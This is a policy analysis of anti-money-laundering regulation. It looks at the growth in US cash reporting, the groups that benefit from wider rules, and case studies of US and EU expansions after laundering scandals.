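Some of the growth comes from inflation rather than from fear or judgement. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Filings rose by about 62 percent between fiscal 2002 and 2023, and reached 21.5 million in fiscal 2025.

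Firms filed about 167 million of these reports from 2014 to 2023, and in 2023 law enforcement agencies looked at fewer than 3 percent of them. An unread report can still be useful years later if its subject becomes a suspect.

The threshold also produces SARs about customers who seem to be splitting deposits to stay below it. At the large banks that sorted their alerts by type in 2017, 18 percent of alerts concerned such customers. The Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026) lists transactions below $10,000 among the most common reasons for filing a SAR, along with doubts about where a customer got the money. As prices rise, more ordinary businesses take in amounts close to the threshold, and more of them appear to be avoiding it.

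GAO reported in 2020 that doubling the cash threshold and the $5,000 threshold for SARs would have cut banks' cash reports by 65 percent in 2018, but their SARs by only 21 percent. Higher thresholds would therefore remove many routine cash reports but leave most of the defensive SARs, which banks file because they fear penalties.

Congress is considering larger changes. Two bills would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and some SAR thresholds from $5,000 to $10,000, with inflation adjustments every five years (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). In March 2026, a House committee sent an amended version of one of them, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), to the full House. In July, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise the cash threshold, and she said Treasury officials might do so, although they had left that increase out of a related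 proposal (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds that would also depend on how long a bank had known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

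## Finding who gains and who pays when the rules widen

Every new duty on a bank creates paid work for the staff who carry it out, the companies that train them and the vendors that sell them software. Several of these groups have asked governments for wider rules, and the owner of the largest certifying body has told investors that demand for its services depends on regulation. There is fair evidence that compliance officers add to what banks must do in practice, but much less evidence that anyone who profits from the rules has changed legislation.

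Nearly all the interested groups publicly stated their positions on a recent Australian reform. Australia had been one of the few FATF members whose AML rules did not cover lawyers, accountants and estate agents. In 2023 and 2024 the government consulted on adding them, along with company service providers and dealers in precious metals and stones, and received more than 270 submissions. A Senate committee then took evidence on the bill, and the Parliament of Australia's *Matters raised in evidence* summarises that evidence. Parliament passed the bill in November 2024, and most of the new duties for these professions began in July 2026.

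### Compliance officers

When the FATF began in 1989, AML compliance was rarely a full-time job. It is now a career with its own exams and conferences. In *New Governors on the Block* (2018), the political economist Eleni Tsingou argues that compliance officers shape the rules as well as apply them. She interviewed 41 bankers, officials and staff of professional associations in Europe, the United States, Hong Kong and China, mostly between 2008 and 2014.

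Tsingou calls the process regulatory creep. Suppose a bank's compliance department sets up a second team to recheck a sample of closed alerts, although no rule requires it. An examiner praises the team in a written report, and from then on the bank can't disband it without a penalty. The examiner next visits another bank and asks why it has no such team. After a few years the second team is compulsory in practice, though no legislature or regulator decided to require it. American officials and bankers both described this pattern to Tsingou. Their agreement is good evidence that it happens, but interviews can't show how much of a bank's compliance work started this way.

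Compliance officers have personal reasons to do more than the law requires. They are trained to avoid all risk, and examiners care more about whether anything went wrong than about how sensibly the bank weighed its risks. The FATF's "risk-based approach" was supposed to let firms concentrate on the most dangerous customers, but Tsingou found that many officers treated flexible standards as strict rules and preferred to drop risky customers altogether. They also learned that the weeks after another bank is fined are a good time to ask for a bigger budget.

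*Between the hammer and the anvil* (Verhage 2008) reports a survey of 74 compliance officers in Belgium, many of whom had complaints about their role. About 77 percent thought the government was loading its own work onto banks, and a third said they lacked the powers or means to do the job. Thirty officers welcomed more specific indicators of suspicion, while 14 wanted more discretion instead. Those 30 wanted clearer rules, which make it easier for officers to prove they did their duty, but not necessarily wider ones. The banking federation distributed the survey and the answers were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how representative they are.

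Verhage argues more broadly that two systems support each other. The "anti-money-laundering complex" consists of the laws and the public and private bodies that carry them out. The "compliance industry" sells those bodies software, data, training and advice. Each new law brings customers to the industry, and the industry's products help banks show that they comply. In 2005, for example, the Belgian regulator told banks to monitor transactions with an automated system unless they could show they didn't need one. Only four of the officers in Verhage's survey said their bank had no monitoring software, and 57 percent hired outside advisers at least occasionally.

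The law did not create all of this demand. More than half the Belgian banks in the sample had a compliance department by 2001, the year the regulator made compliance officers compulsory, and 15 officers said their bank had developed its own software. But Verhage worried that too many people now had a stake in the system for anyone to question it. At industry conferences, Tsingou likewise heard little discussion of whether the rules reduced crime. *Governing money laundering risk through professionalization* (Tsingou, 2021) reports that this had begun to change by 2020, when members of the profession were talking openly about value for money, though they still hardly raised questions about privacy.

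Speaking up may also hurt a person's career. Mariola Marzouk and Nicholas Gilmour, writing as members of the industry in *Behind the AML RegTech veil*, say that a "head down, keep quiet" culture often helps people get ahead. This is their opinion, not a measured effect.

### The business of certification

Most certified AML officers qualified through the Association of Certified Anti-Money Laundering Specialists (ACAMS). It had about 20,000 members in 2010 and now has more than 120,000. Despite its name, it is a business, and the French investment company Wendel has owned nearly all of it since 2022.

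Wendel's investor presentation *ACAMS* (2022) lists three lasting sources of demand: the extent and enforcement of regulation, the industries it covers, and the size and sophistication of compliance departments. One plan for growth was to sell to industries "newly covered by AML regulations". A first certificate cost about $1,500 and a renewal about $275, which the presentation describes as a low expense that protects customers from regulatory risk and "signals proficiency to regulators".

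ACAMS therefore has an obvious interest in wider rules. Tsingou reports that ACAMS strongly encouraged regulators to discuss making some form of certification compulsory for AML staff. It does not seem to have won a general legal requirement in the United States, though employers often ask for the certificate anyway. The programme rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April has four core parts, which are internal policies and controls, independent testing, a compliance officer based in the United States, and continuing staff training, but it does not list a certificate among them. The proposal is meant to make AML programmes more efficient, but it would keep the demand for training and testing.

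ACAMS's revenue rose by about 13 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, but growth has since slowed to a little over 4 percent a year. Revenue was $98 million in 2022, according to Wendel (2024), and $111.5 million in 2025, according to Wendel's *ACAMS* company page. The company has turned to fraud training and to customers outside finance for growth. About 55 percent of sales come from outside the United States, so American customers spend roughly $50 million a year, less than 2 percent of even the lowest estimate of American compliance costs. ACAMS's fees are a far smaller financial stake than the salaries of compliance staff.

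### Software vendors, consultants and monitors

*Global corporate crime-fighters* (Liss and Sharman, 2015) describes a market in which private companies fight cross-border crime by selling services to other companies. One of the best-known products is World-Check, a database of people, organisations and countries that might pose a risk. It combines official lists with names its own researchers have added, so a private company helps decide whom banks treat as suspicious.

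The size of the market for AML regtech is uncertain, because firms may also use the same product for sanctions screening and fraud detection. Some vendors publish research that also serves as marketing, as LexisNexis does with its cost surveys.

It is rare for a vendor to set out in public exactly which rules it wants, but Anthony Quinn did so in 2024. Quinn founded Arctic Intelligence, an Australian company that sells risk-assessment software. The Australian government had proposed that firms review their assessments of laundering risk at least every four years. In his submission, *Reforming Australia's anti-money laundering and counter-terrorism financing regime*, Quinn called this "ridiculous" and argued for a review every year. He also wanted:

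- an independent review of every firm's AML programme at least every two years;
- an explanation from any firm that used spreadsheets instead of regtech for its risk assessment;
- AML duties for dealers in other expensive goods, and for estate agents' letting and property management.

Most of these changes would have brought Quinn's company customers, though they might still have been sensible. He pointed out that a pandemic and a war in Europe had changed the risks within four years, and that poor risk assessments had featured in Australia's major AML cases. But he also said that the FATF recommends an assessment "at least annually". Its Recommendations only require firms to keep their assessments up to date.

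The Act requires both reviews at least every three years. It does not make firms justify their spreadsheets, and it leaves out car dealers and ordinary lettings. Quinn therefore got little from this list beyond a slightly shorter interval for risk assessments than the government first proposed. Other submissions could have asked for the same change, so it may have had nothing to do with him.

Vendors can also make money when governments simplify the rules. A bank under pressure to cut costs may replace staff with software, and any rule change, even a simplification, can require it to pay for an update. Quinn agreed with the proposal to streamline checks on low-risk customers, though he had comments on the details. Marzouk and Gilmour's *AML RegTech* reports that Innovate Finance, a financial technology association in Britain, proposed that regulators apply a "RegTech test" to new regulations.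 Vendors would benefit from rules that suit their software, however many rules there are.

Consultants are in much the same position. KordaMentha, an Australian advisory firm that works on financial crime, welcomed the bill and warned the Senate committee about the FATF's grey list. It cited an IMF working paper which found that capital inflows to listed countries fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. It also asked for firms to be given enough time to adapt, which would have helped its clients.

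Monitors, such as the one FinCEN imposed on TD Bank for four years, get their work from penalties more than from the scope of the law, so they have an interest in strict enforcement. The bank pays their fees, which are usually confidential. There seems to be no published record of monitors lobbying for wider rules, so any influence they have on the rules is undemonstrated.

### Police, governments and assessors

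Police get information from anti-money-laundering rules, while private firms pay to collect it. The Australian Federal Police told the Senate committee that the bill would bring "tangible operational benefits", and the country's criminal intelligence agency also supported it. Both agencies got the bill they wanted, though the government had already decided to pursue it.

Public agencies don't always want more reports. In 2007 the Belgian government introduced 13 indicators of serious tax fraud. The financial intelligence unit, the regulator and the banks treated them as signals to consider, but the government insisted that a single indicator obliged a bank to report, and the unit had to accept this. Verhage notes that the government justified the indicators by pointing to the much larger number of reports in the Netherlands. But the Dutch had already largely dropped a similar system after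 an evaluation found that more reports did not make it more effective.

Other parts of government have a financial and foreign policy stake in the rules. Halliday and colleagues mention occasional complaints that New York's bank supervisor funds its work by pressing banks into settlements. The anti-money-laundering system also supports US financial sanctions, which have led to some of the largest penalties, including about $9 billion from the French bank BNP Paribas. Those sanctions have also helped the United States put pressure on Iran and North Korea.

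Authoritarian governments gain a respectable way to watch their opponents and charge them with laundering or tax evasion. Halliday and colleagues say research on this is at an early stage, and they do not claim such governments have influenced the FATF for this purpose. Journalists and campaigners also use the records to trace money that officials have stolen.

FATF assessors often come from the same profession as the people they assess. Tsingou describes friendly relations between officials and bankers at ACAMS events, where time in government counts as an advantage in a compliance career. An assessor who hopes to work for a bank has little reason to conclude that a whole category of compliance work is useless. But according to Halliday and colleagues, countries may also go easy on each other because they expect similar treatment. It is unclear which effect is larger.

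Assessments can help officials argue for a new law. The Australian Attorney-General's Department told the Senate that Australia was 0 percent compliant with the standards on regulating lawyers and similar professions, compared with an average of 74 percent across the FATF. It warned that further delay could put the country on the grey list. Louis de Koker, a law professor, was less alarmed and pointed out that no country had ever fully complied with the FATF's standards.

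### Campaigners

Transparency International, an anti-corruption group that sells no software, applauded the Australian bill and suggested ways to strengthen it. In April 2026 Transparency International U.S. published a coalition letter urging Congress to extend AML safeguards to corporate service providers, the firms that set up and run companies for clients. It has also pressed for tougher AML provisions in a bill on cryptocurrency markets.

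Campaigners have won some of these arguments and lost others. Australia extended its rules to the professions they were worried about, but FinCEN exempted American companies from the ownership database. Halliday and colleagues observe that advocacy groups tend to support strict enforcement and take less interest in its costs, partly because they have kept themselves outside the rules. That makes them less reliable judges of the costs, but it doesn't mean their belief in the rules is insincere.

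Economists call alliances like this "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, and bootleggers profited from them. The two groups did not need to coordinate. Similarly, a campaigner can make a moral case for wider AML rules that would sound much less convincing from a software salesman.

### Banks on both sides

Banks pay for most of the system and regularly ask for relief. American securities firms and investment funds regularly ask for it too. In June 2026 their trade groups responded to FinCEN's proposed programme rule. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, warned that without clearer expectations its members would never escape "check-the-box compliance". The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents funds, wanted FinCEN to reform the rules on identifying and checking customers at the same time as the programme rule.

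Yet financial firms may support wider rules for other people. The Australian Financial Markets Association (AFMA), whose members include banks and securities companies, said it had long supported both simplifying AML law and extending it to lawyers, accountants and estate agents. The Australian Banking Association also praised the bill overall, but complained that its new customer checks would force banks to redesign their systems "at great cost and no identifiable benefit". This combination makes commercial sense because if lawyers and estate agents check their clients, banks may receive fewer customers with dirty money through them, at little cost.

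Large banks may also gain from rules they complain about, because fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. A monitoring system that cost every bank $2 million a year would equal 0.2 percent of revenue for a bank that takes in $1 billion, but 20 percent for a new rival that takes in $10 million. Real compliance costs rise with size, so the actual gap is much smaller, roughly three to one in GAO's sample.

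Halliday and colleagues suggest that large banks may regard the rules partly as a barrier to new competitors, and may not mind costs that every bank must bear. This is plausible, but they infer it from the costs, not from anything banks have said or done. One Belgian officer in Verhage's survey gave a simpler reason for wanting strict enforcement, saying that customers shop around for the bank that asks the fewest questions.

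The largest banks also write some of the standards themselves, which gives them much more direct influence than a letter to a parliamentary committee. In 2000 some of them founded the Wolfsberg Group, which had 13 members when Tsingou wrote about it. It publishes AML guidelines for international banking, first for private banking with wealthy clients and later for monitoring customers and transactions. The guidelines are voluntary, but large banks can press smaller ones to adopt similar measures by refusing to do business with those that don't.

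### Those who pay

Small firms had an official representative in the Australian debate, but they didn't oppose the reform outright. *Reforming Australia's Anti-Money Laundering and Counter Terrorism Financing Regime* (2024), from the government's small business ombudsman (ASBFEO), supported the aim of covering the new professions and accepted that falling short of the FATF's standards could harm the economy. The Real Estate Institute of Queensland also supported the aim, but thought a seller's agent should not have to check the buyer. Lawyers supported it "in principle" but objected to the burden and the rushed timetable.

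Once nearly everyone accepted that the country must satisfy the FATF, they argued mostly about details and dates. Even the financial firms had limited success on these. AFMA asked for at least 18 months to prepare, but existing firms got about 16 months between the bill's passage and the start of their new duties.

The legal profession has avoided the cost of these rules more successfully than most other groups. Halliday and colleagues note that the United States pushes other countries to follow the FATF's standards but has been unable to meet them for its own lawyers, who argue that reporting on clients would violate confidentiality. Lawyers are well organised and know how legislation works, and the cost would fall directly on them.

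Ordinary customers have none of these advantages. A borrower who spends an extra hour on mortgage paperwork probably doesn't know how much of it comes from AML rules, and an hour is too little to campaign about. People whose bank closes their account because of a mistaken alert or a faulty algorithm are hurt much more, but they are scattered and may never learn the reason. Some risk criteria also correlate closely with race or sex, so a bank can exclude certain groups more often without intending to.

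Migrants who send money home depend on others to speak for them. When banks closed the accounts of money transmitters, international charities and religious organisations took up the migrants' case, with some success. In October 2014 the FATF said banks should assess customers case by case and not cut off whole classes of them, but this did not oblige any bank to keep an account open.

Small charities face extra registration and reporting, and some have lost their bank accounts. But a coalition of non-profits campaigned successfully for the FATF to rewrite its recommendation on non-profit organisations. The June 2016 revision dropped the earlier claim that they were "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse.

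### Separating influence from interest

A group can profit from AML rules without having influenced them. To show influence, a researcher has to find a decision that would probably have been different without the group. Four kinds of record could help.

Consultation responses are the easiest to get, and they are most useful when a group asked for something the government had not already planned. The Australian police supported a reform the government had already proposed, so their success is weak evidence of their influence. Quinn's request for yearly risk assessments, which mostly failed, is a better test because it contradicted the government's plan, but it is a very small sample of one vendor in one country.

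Lobbying disclosures could show how hard a group tried to influence the rules. In the United States, lobbyists regularly report what they earn or spend and which bills they work on, but they don't have to say which side they took. A large data company may also lobby on privacy and policing, so its total would overstate its effort on AML. There seems to be no published study of how much AML vendors spend on lobbying, or how that compares with what banks spend on asking for relief.

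People often move between government and industry. Tsingou found that the largest banks recruited former regulators and senior police officers to run their compliance departments. This gives the two sides shared contacts and probably a shared outlook. The evidence of influence would be stronger if officials who later joined banks or vendors had made different decisions from colleagues who stayed, but nobody appears to have made that comparison for AML.

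The most convincing evidence that a group influenced a rule would be wording that appears in its submission, is missing from the government's draft and then appears in the final rule. The closest example here is the FATF's revision on non-profits, but the group that succeeded there was burdened by the rules and wanted them narrowed. A systematic comparison of drafts, submissions and final texts might find many examples of groups that gained from wider rules and succeeded in widening them. Without such a comparison, it is impossible to say how often vendors or certifying bodies get the rules they want.

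Outside pressure explains the timing of Australia's expansion better than the interests of domestic beneficiaries, which had existed all along. By Quinn's count, Australian governments failed for 16 years to extend the rules to the new professions, although vendors would have profited from the change and some financial firms had long supported it. The bill passed with a FATF evaluation due in 2026, and the Attorney-General's Department told the Senate that the new duties had to be in place before the evaluation began. The beneficiaries may still have helped by making the outside pressure more persuasive. KordaMentha and AFMA both warned the committee about the grey list, but so did the Property Council, many of whose members stood to bear some of the costs.

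## How evidence of failure becomes a case for wider rules

Governments have mostly responded to disappointing results from anti-money-laundering rules by widening the rules. Officials justify new duties by saying that criminals have moved to a business the existing rules don't cover, or that banks and supervisors applied those rules badly. They seldom claim that the existing rules work well.

Either explanation can be true. Suppose the state that introduced yearly car inspections finds that accidents haven't fallen. One official says people with unsafe cars have switched to motorcycles, so the state should inspect motorcycles. Another says garages are passing cars they should fail, so the state should inspect the garages. An economist says worn brakes and tyres cause very few accidents, so the state should stop inspecting cars. The accident total fits all three explanations. To choose between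 them, the state would have to look at motorcycle accidents, retest some cars that passed, and find out how many crashes involved a mechanical fault. Otherwise, the people who run the inspections will probably choose the explanation, and they are unlikely to conclude that inspections should stop.

Applying the same check to AML rules means asking whether the official text gives failure as the reason for a new duty, whether anyone considered narrowing the rules instead, and whether anyone measured the results. Four well-known expansions illustrate how the argument works, but because all four ended in new duties, we can't use them to estimate how often it succeeds.

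### Split deposits and the 1986 law

For most of its first fifteen years, the Bank Secrecy Act was poorly enforced. GAO told the Senate in 1985 that neither the private sector nor the Treasury had paid much attention to the act's reporting rules. Once enforcement increased, the Treasury fell behind in processing the cash reports, but it had cleared the backlog by the time the Senate Judiciary Committee published *Money Laundering Crimes Act of 1986* (1986).

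The committee was more troubled that the Act, which made banks report large cash transactions, did not clearly forbid customers to split a transaction into smaller ones to avoid the report. In 1985 and 1986, three federal appeals courts refused to treat splitting as a crime, although other rulings had upheld convictions. The committee wrote the new offence of splitting transactions expressly to override those three decisions. Stephen Trott, a senior Justice Department official, told the senators that no amendment could make the Act cover some forms of laundering, and he wanted a law against laundering itself.

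The official text cites failure, and for split deposits the remedy closely fits that failure. Critics also got the bill narrowed. Earlier versions would have allowed prosecutors to convict people who merely had "reason to know" that money was dirty, or who recklessly ignored the signs. A bankers' representative objected that a teller could then be charged for accepting a pay cheque from a company with a criminal conviction. The Senate Judiciary Committee required actual knowledge instead, though it counted deliberate blindness as knowledge. It also dropped a plan for the Treasury to review every bank's list of exempt customers each quarter, after a former Treasury official pointed out that the department could barely keep up with the reports it already had.

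All this made the additions smaller but did not reduce the existing duties. There was also no baseline for measuring results. The committee's figure for the size of the problem, $150 billion a year from drugs, gambling and vice, came from a newspaper article. Nobody seems to have shown since then that the 1986 law reduced laundering.

Eight years later, Congress had to fix the offence of splitting deposits. In January 1994 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that prosecutors must prove the customer knew that splitting was illegal. According to the Congressional Record's *General Leave* (1994), the House voted that March to require proof only that the customer intended to avoid a report, and the change became law that year.

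### Money transmitters and the 1994 law

The same 1994 law, the Money Laundering Suppression Act, extended federal oversight to businesses that criminals had supposedly begun using instead of banks. Representative Stephen Neal told the House that as banks got better at spotting laundering schemes, launderers had increasingly turned to money transmitters and cheque cashers. In its formal findings, reproduced in the US Code (2020), Congress called money transmitters "largely unregulated". They already had to keep records and report large cash transactions, but the Treasury did not know who they all were, so the new law made them register.

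Neal attributes the problem to the success of the banks' checks, since launderers would otherwise have had no reason to leave the banks. Figures on how much money had moved would have strengthened his argument, but the House heard only that launderers put $110 billion a year, or perhaps $300 billion, through the financial system.

Congress did try to reduce reporting. Firms had filed nearly 54 million cash reports since 1970, and a week before the House debate, GAO testified that the number of filings could and should come down. Neal called reports on lawful transactions "the chaff in which the kernels of illegitimate transactions hide". The bill aimed to cut filings by 30 percent by exempting customers such as government agencies and listed companies.

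The reduction didn't last. Firms filed about 11.2 million cash reports in the year before the law passed. Congress wanted about 3.3 million fewer, according to GAO's *FinCEN's Regulatory Process and Status*, but GAO reports that firms filed more than 15 million in 2006. Inflation and growth in cash business explain some of the increase, but banks were also slow to use the exemptions. Institutions told FinCEN they feared punishment if an exemption turned out to be wrong, according to CU Times' *Financial institutions are not taking advantage of CTR exemptions* (2002). Filing was safer, which is also why banks file defensive suspicious activity reports (SARs). A government can therefore narrow the rules on paper without changing much of what banks do.

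Registration fared little better. The law set a deadline of March 1995, but FinCEN had not proposed the detailed rules by then, as the chairman of the House Subcommittee on General Oversight and Investigations complained. FinCEN finished them in 1999 and did not require anyone to register until the end of 2001, seven years after Congress passed the law.

By January 2004 about 16,100 businesses had registered. The Treasury's Office of Inspector General, in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2005), compared this with a 1997 estimate of 122,000 locations offering money services. FinCEN reasonably replied that many of these were agents of larger companies and did not have to register. But when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checked nearly 9,500 businesses in its own database, about a quarter appeared to have needed to register but had not. The IRS also had to examine these businesses, and at the pace it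 was going, it could have taken up to 24 years to visit each one once. FinCEN had not penalised anyone for failing to register, partly because it feared driving the businesses underground.

The inspector general also found that FinCEN had no measure of what registration achieved and could offer only anecdotes. FinCEN agreed to develop some measures and began drafting a proposal to require every location to register, including agents. It was responding to evidence that a duty wasn't working by proposing to apply it to more businesses, before anyone knew whether it was useful. Agents ultimately kept their exemption, even when FinCEN revised its definitions in 2011.

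Other reviewers kept finding the same weakness. GAO reported in December 2006 that in the previous year the IRS had examined 3.5 percent of the non-bank firms it knew about, and that it did not know what share of them complied. GAO recommended a joint strategy and a better manual. New York's banking superintendent wanted a federal law that would let states enforce the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Bank Secrecy Act Requirements*. These remedies make sense if supervising small transmitters helps catch criminals, but neither audit tried to establish whether it does.

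In the *Money Laundering Suppression Act of 1994*, Congress required annual reports on two counts of paperwork, how far the number of cash reports had fallen and how many suspicious transactions firms had reported.

### The Panama Papers and company ownership

The leak from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca became public on April 3, 2016. Just over a month later, the White House (2016) cited the leak when it announced the rule requiring banks to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts.

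The Treasury had been working on the rule since 2012, well before the scandal that appears to have prompted it. The law firm Pillsbury (2016) wrote that officials fast-tracked the rule in 2016 and finished it 33 days after the leak. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing much more than its content.

Campaigners immediately asked for wider rules. The rule required banks to identify one senior manager of a company and anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it. If five partners each owned 20 percent, the bank would not have to identify any of them except one who was also that manager. Global Financial Integrity, which campaigns against illicit money flows, welcomed the rule but asked Congress to fix its "serious gaps". Its argument did not depend on the rule's results, since banks did not have to comply until May 2018.

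The EU had even less evidence to go on when it proposed wider rules. It adopted its Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive in May 2015 and gave member states until mid-2017 to put it into effect, but the European Commission proposed amending it in July 2016. The Commission's *Questions and Answers* gave recent terrorist attacks and the Panama Papers as the reasons. The most prominent change, according to the Tax Journal (2016), was to open registers of company owners to the public. (The EU's highest court struck down general public access in 2022.) Because the directive wasn't yet fully in force, the Panama Papers could only show that the earlier rules had failed, and nobody could know whether the 2015 version would have been enough.

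The EU may already have been narrowing its rules before the amendment. Five days after the leak, the Tax Justice Network's *As Panama Papers break, Europe plans to water down company ownership transparency* (2016) claimed that the EU was about to relax its requirements for shell companies. The group was campaigning for stricter rules, so its account may be one-sided. If it was right, the scandal also prevented that relaxation, an effect much harder to trace than a new law.

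In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published another leak, the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 SARs covering about $2 trillion in transactions. Banks had often kept serving the customers they reported. If the reports were right, the fault this time was that the authorities had information and had not used it, which more reporting would not fix. Within four months, Congress ordered FinCEN to build the ownership register from which FinCEN has since exempted domestic companies. Here too, the legislation was under way before the leak, as the House had passed a version of the bill in October 2019.

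### Danske Bank and the EU's new authority

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, had a small branch in Estonia until 2019. About $230 billion in suspicious money went through the branch between 2007 and 2015, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Sanctions Enforcement and Money Laundering*. The warning signs were obvious. In 2013 the branch's business with foreign customers earned a 402 percent return on the capital allocated to it, compared with 6.9 percent for the whole group. Halliday and colleagues add that a bank manager told the board about the problem years before it became public.

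The law already required Danske to check these customers, so a gap in coverage can't explain this case. The Danish and Estonian supervisors both seem to have known something about the branch's failings in 2007. Each later argued that the other was at least partly responsible. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, opened an inquiry into both. In April 2019 its board, whose voting members are the national supervisors, rejected a critical draft and closed the inquiry without findings.

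After that, it was hard to argue that national supervisors would police one another. Policymakers and researchers called for the EU to take over some of the work, and in May 2024 it adopted a package built mainly on two regulations. One created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), and the other set out a single rulebook that applies directly in every member state. The AMLA regulation refers to weaknesses in the old system, which had relied heavily on national authorities.

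A central supervisor is a sensible response to two national supervisors each expecting the other to act. Parts of the rulebook are harder to connect with Danske. It will cover professional football clubs and agents from 2029, and it bans cash payments of more than €10,000 to businesses, but neither change would have stopped a payment at the Estonian branch. The Commission considered options for supervision ranging from leaving it with national authorities to putting every covered firm under direct EU supervision, and none would have reduced what firms had to do.

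AMLA opened in Frankfurt in July 2025 and took over the European Banking Authority's AML work at the start of 2026. Under the 2024 timetable, most of the rulebook applies from July 2027, and AMLA will begin directly supervising about 40 high-risk financial firms in 2028. So it is too early to measure results, though the Commission must evaluate the authority every five years.

Economists writing in FREE Policy Briefs doubted that central supervision would be enough and thought it would be expensive. They proposed paying launderers' accountants, lawyers and other helpers for information that leads to seizures. American whistleblower programmes in other fields pay 10 to 30 percent of what the government recovers or collects in fines. Such rewards are attractive because they could work even if customer checks did not.

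| Expansion | Did officials cite failure? | Did they consider narrower rules? | Did anyone measure the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law of 1986 | Yes, court rulings and weak enforcement | They narrowed the bill but not the existing duties | No known study of its effect on laundering |
| US law of 1994 | Yes, launderers had moved to businesses outside banking | Yes, they planned to cut cash reports by 30 percent | Reports and registrations, but not crime |
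| Ownership rules of 2016 | Yes, in the United States and the EU | The EU may have been about to relax its rules | Costs at a few American banks, but not crime |
| EU package of 2024 | Yes, weak national supervision | No option would have reduced firms' duties | Too early |

The first column of answers proves little on its own, because lawmakers nearly always say something is wrong with a law when they change it, including when they deregulate. The last column is better evidence of a problem, because governments used failures to justify new duties and then did not find out whether the duties had fixed them.

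### Why disappointing results don't bring the rules down

Halliday and colleagues ask of the whole international system, "Why doesn't it fail?" Their answer is partly that it works a little, and partly that the people it hurts are scattered or weak. They also think it rests on a "plausible folk theory", a story that sounds right and few people examine. In this story, crime produces billions of dollars in dirty money, the money destabilises markets and governments, and the FATF's rules reduce both the crime and the damage.

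The story is short, fits what most people already believe about criminals, and is vague enough for groups with different aims to support it. Its claim that laundering causes instability is the easiest to question. People usually blame laundering for a few national crises, including those in Nauru in 2000 and Latvia in 2018. Halliday and colleagues think fear that a scandal would bring international AML sanctions and a run on the banks better explains these crises. If so, the threat of sanctions caused some of the instability that the rules are supposed to prevent.

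The story survives poor results partly because governments keep giving the system new aims. Each new aim makes the record on the old one matter less, and has no record of its own yet. Rules aimed at terrorism are also hard to criticise. Figures from Britain's independent monitor of counter-terrorism suggest that the government rarely has financial information about the terrorists it detects, but few politicians would want to remove a rule that might stop an attack.

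Governments abroad don't resist much either. Poor countries can more easily pass the laws that the FATF asks for and then neglect them than oppose them. This neglect guarantees that assessors will find a failure of enforcement next time. The governments with the strongest motive to object include some very corrupt ones. When a ruler such as Suharto in Indonesia falls and turns out to have hidden a fortune abroad, other developing countries find it harder to argue for reform.

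Halliday and colleagues give fourteen reasons, which is too many to show which ones matter. Judge and Kashyap offer a simpler account of why the American rules keep expanding. Congress often amends the law when it learns of a weakness in how the rules work. It is more likely to learn of a loophole than of a useless form that wastes clerks' time, because only the loophole eventually turns up in a criminal case, with a defendant and a sum of money.

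A shock can also remove opposition without supplying any evidence. Banks had strongly resisted customer due diligence, the duty to check who their customers are, but after the attacks of September 2001, Congress imposed it without meaningful resistance. Yet Halliday and colleagues doubt that any monitoring would have noticed the $500,000 or less that entered the country to pay for the attacks. The rules are sometimes cut back, though. Apart from the attempt to cut cash reports, Congress in 1996 repealed a 1992 provision that would have made banks identify and report on customers that were financial institutions, as the US Code's *Money and Finance* records.

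Ronald Pol argues that governments treat every scandal as a fault in how someone applied the rules, keep "fixing" the same faults, and never ask whether the basic design is wrong. In a 2020 paper on responses to laundering scandals, which FREE Policy Briefs cite, he listed 22 papers that had already found gaps between what the rules were meant to do and what they did.

The American record supports him on the supervision of non-bank firms. Auditors found serious failings in that supervision in 2005 and 2006, and Judge and Kashyap, citing a 2018 inspector general's report, still call it far from effective. The record doesn't support him on split deposits, where Congress closed the loophole, reopened it through careless drafting, and closed it again. It is fair to call a design bad when the same fault keeps coming back and nobody can say what fixing it would achieve. Repeated repairs alone don't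 prove that a design is bad, just as repeated updates don't prove that antivirus software is useless.

### When the gap really is the problem

Supporters of wider rules have a strong reply. A launderer can choose where to take his money, so he goes to the cheapest place. What he pays depends on the weakest link:

cost of laundering = the lowest cost among all the channels he can use

Suppose money can be laundered through any of ten channels, each of which costs launderers 3 percent without customer checks and 12 percent with them. If a government spends a lot of money to cover nine channels, launderers still pay 3 percent by using the tenth, and an accurate evaluation would find no effect. Covering the tenth channel raises the price to 12 percent, so that last extension produces the entire benefit. Repealing the first nine because of the disappointing evaluation would have been a mistake.

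Real channels are less interchangeable. A money transmitter in a small town can't take in a cartel's whole income without attracting attention, so covering the banks raises costs for some criminals. But money does move between channels. After Caribbean financial centres tightened their rules in 2009, the American counties with close links to them gained firms that looked like fronts. Partial coverage can therefore cause rules to fail, and Neal's reasoning in 1994 was correct even though he had no figures.

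The same formula limits what an extension can achieve. If a hawala dealer would move the money for 5 percent and no government can find him, extending the rules to the tenth channel raises the price from 3 to 5 percent, and nothing the banks do will raise it further. The Dutch traffickers who sent cash to Colombia by courier paid 10 to 15 percent. Customer checks can add at most roughly that much to the costs of criminals like them, however many trades the rules cover, unless the police also make it harder to smuggle cash.

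Criminals can also easily use a channel that the rules cover if one firm in it lets them through. As FREE Policy Briefs point out, even a very small rate of non-compliance can do great damage, and Danske's Estonian branch was tiny. This helps explain why good rules might produce bad results, and it supports AMLA's plan to concentrate on the riskiest firms. But if a single careless branch can undo the work of thousands of careful ones, the system needs nearly perfect compliance from every firm it covers, and each new trade adds firms that might be careless. The audits of American money transmitters found compliance far below that standard.

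### Evidence that could change someone's mind

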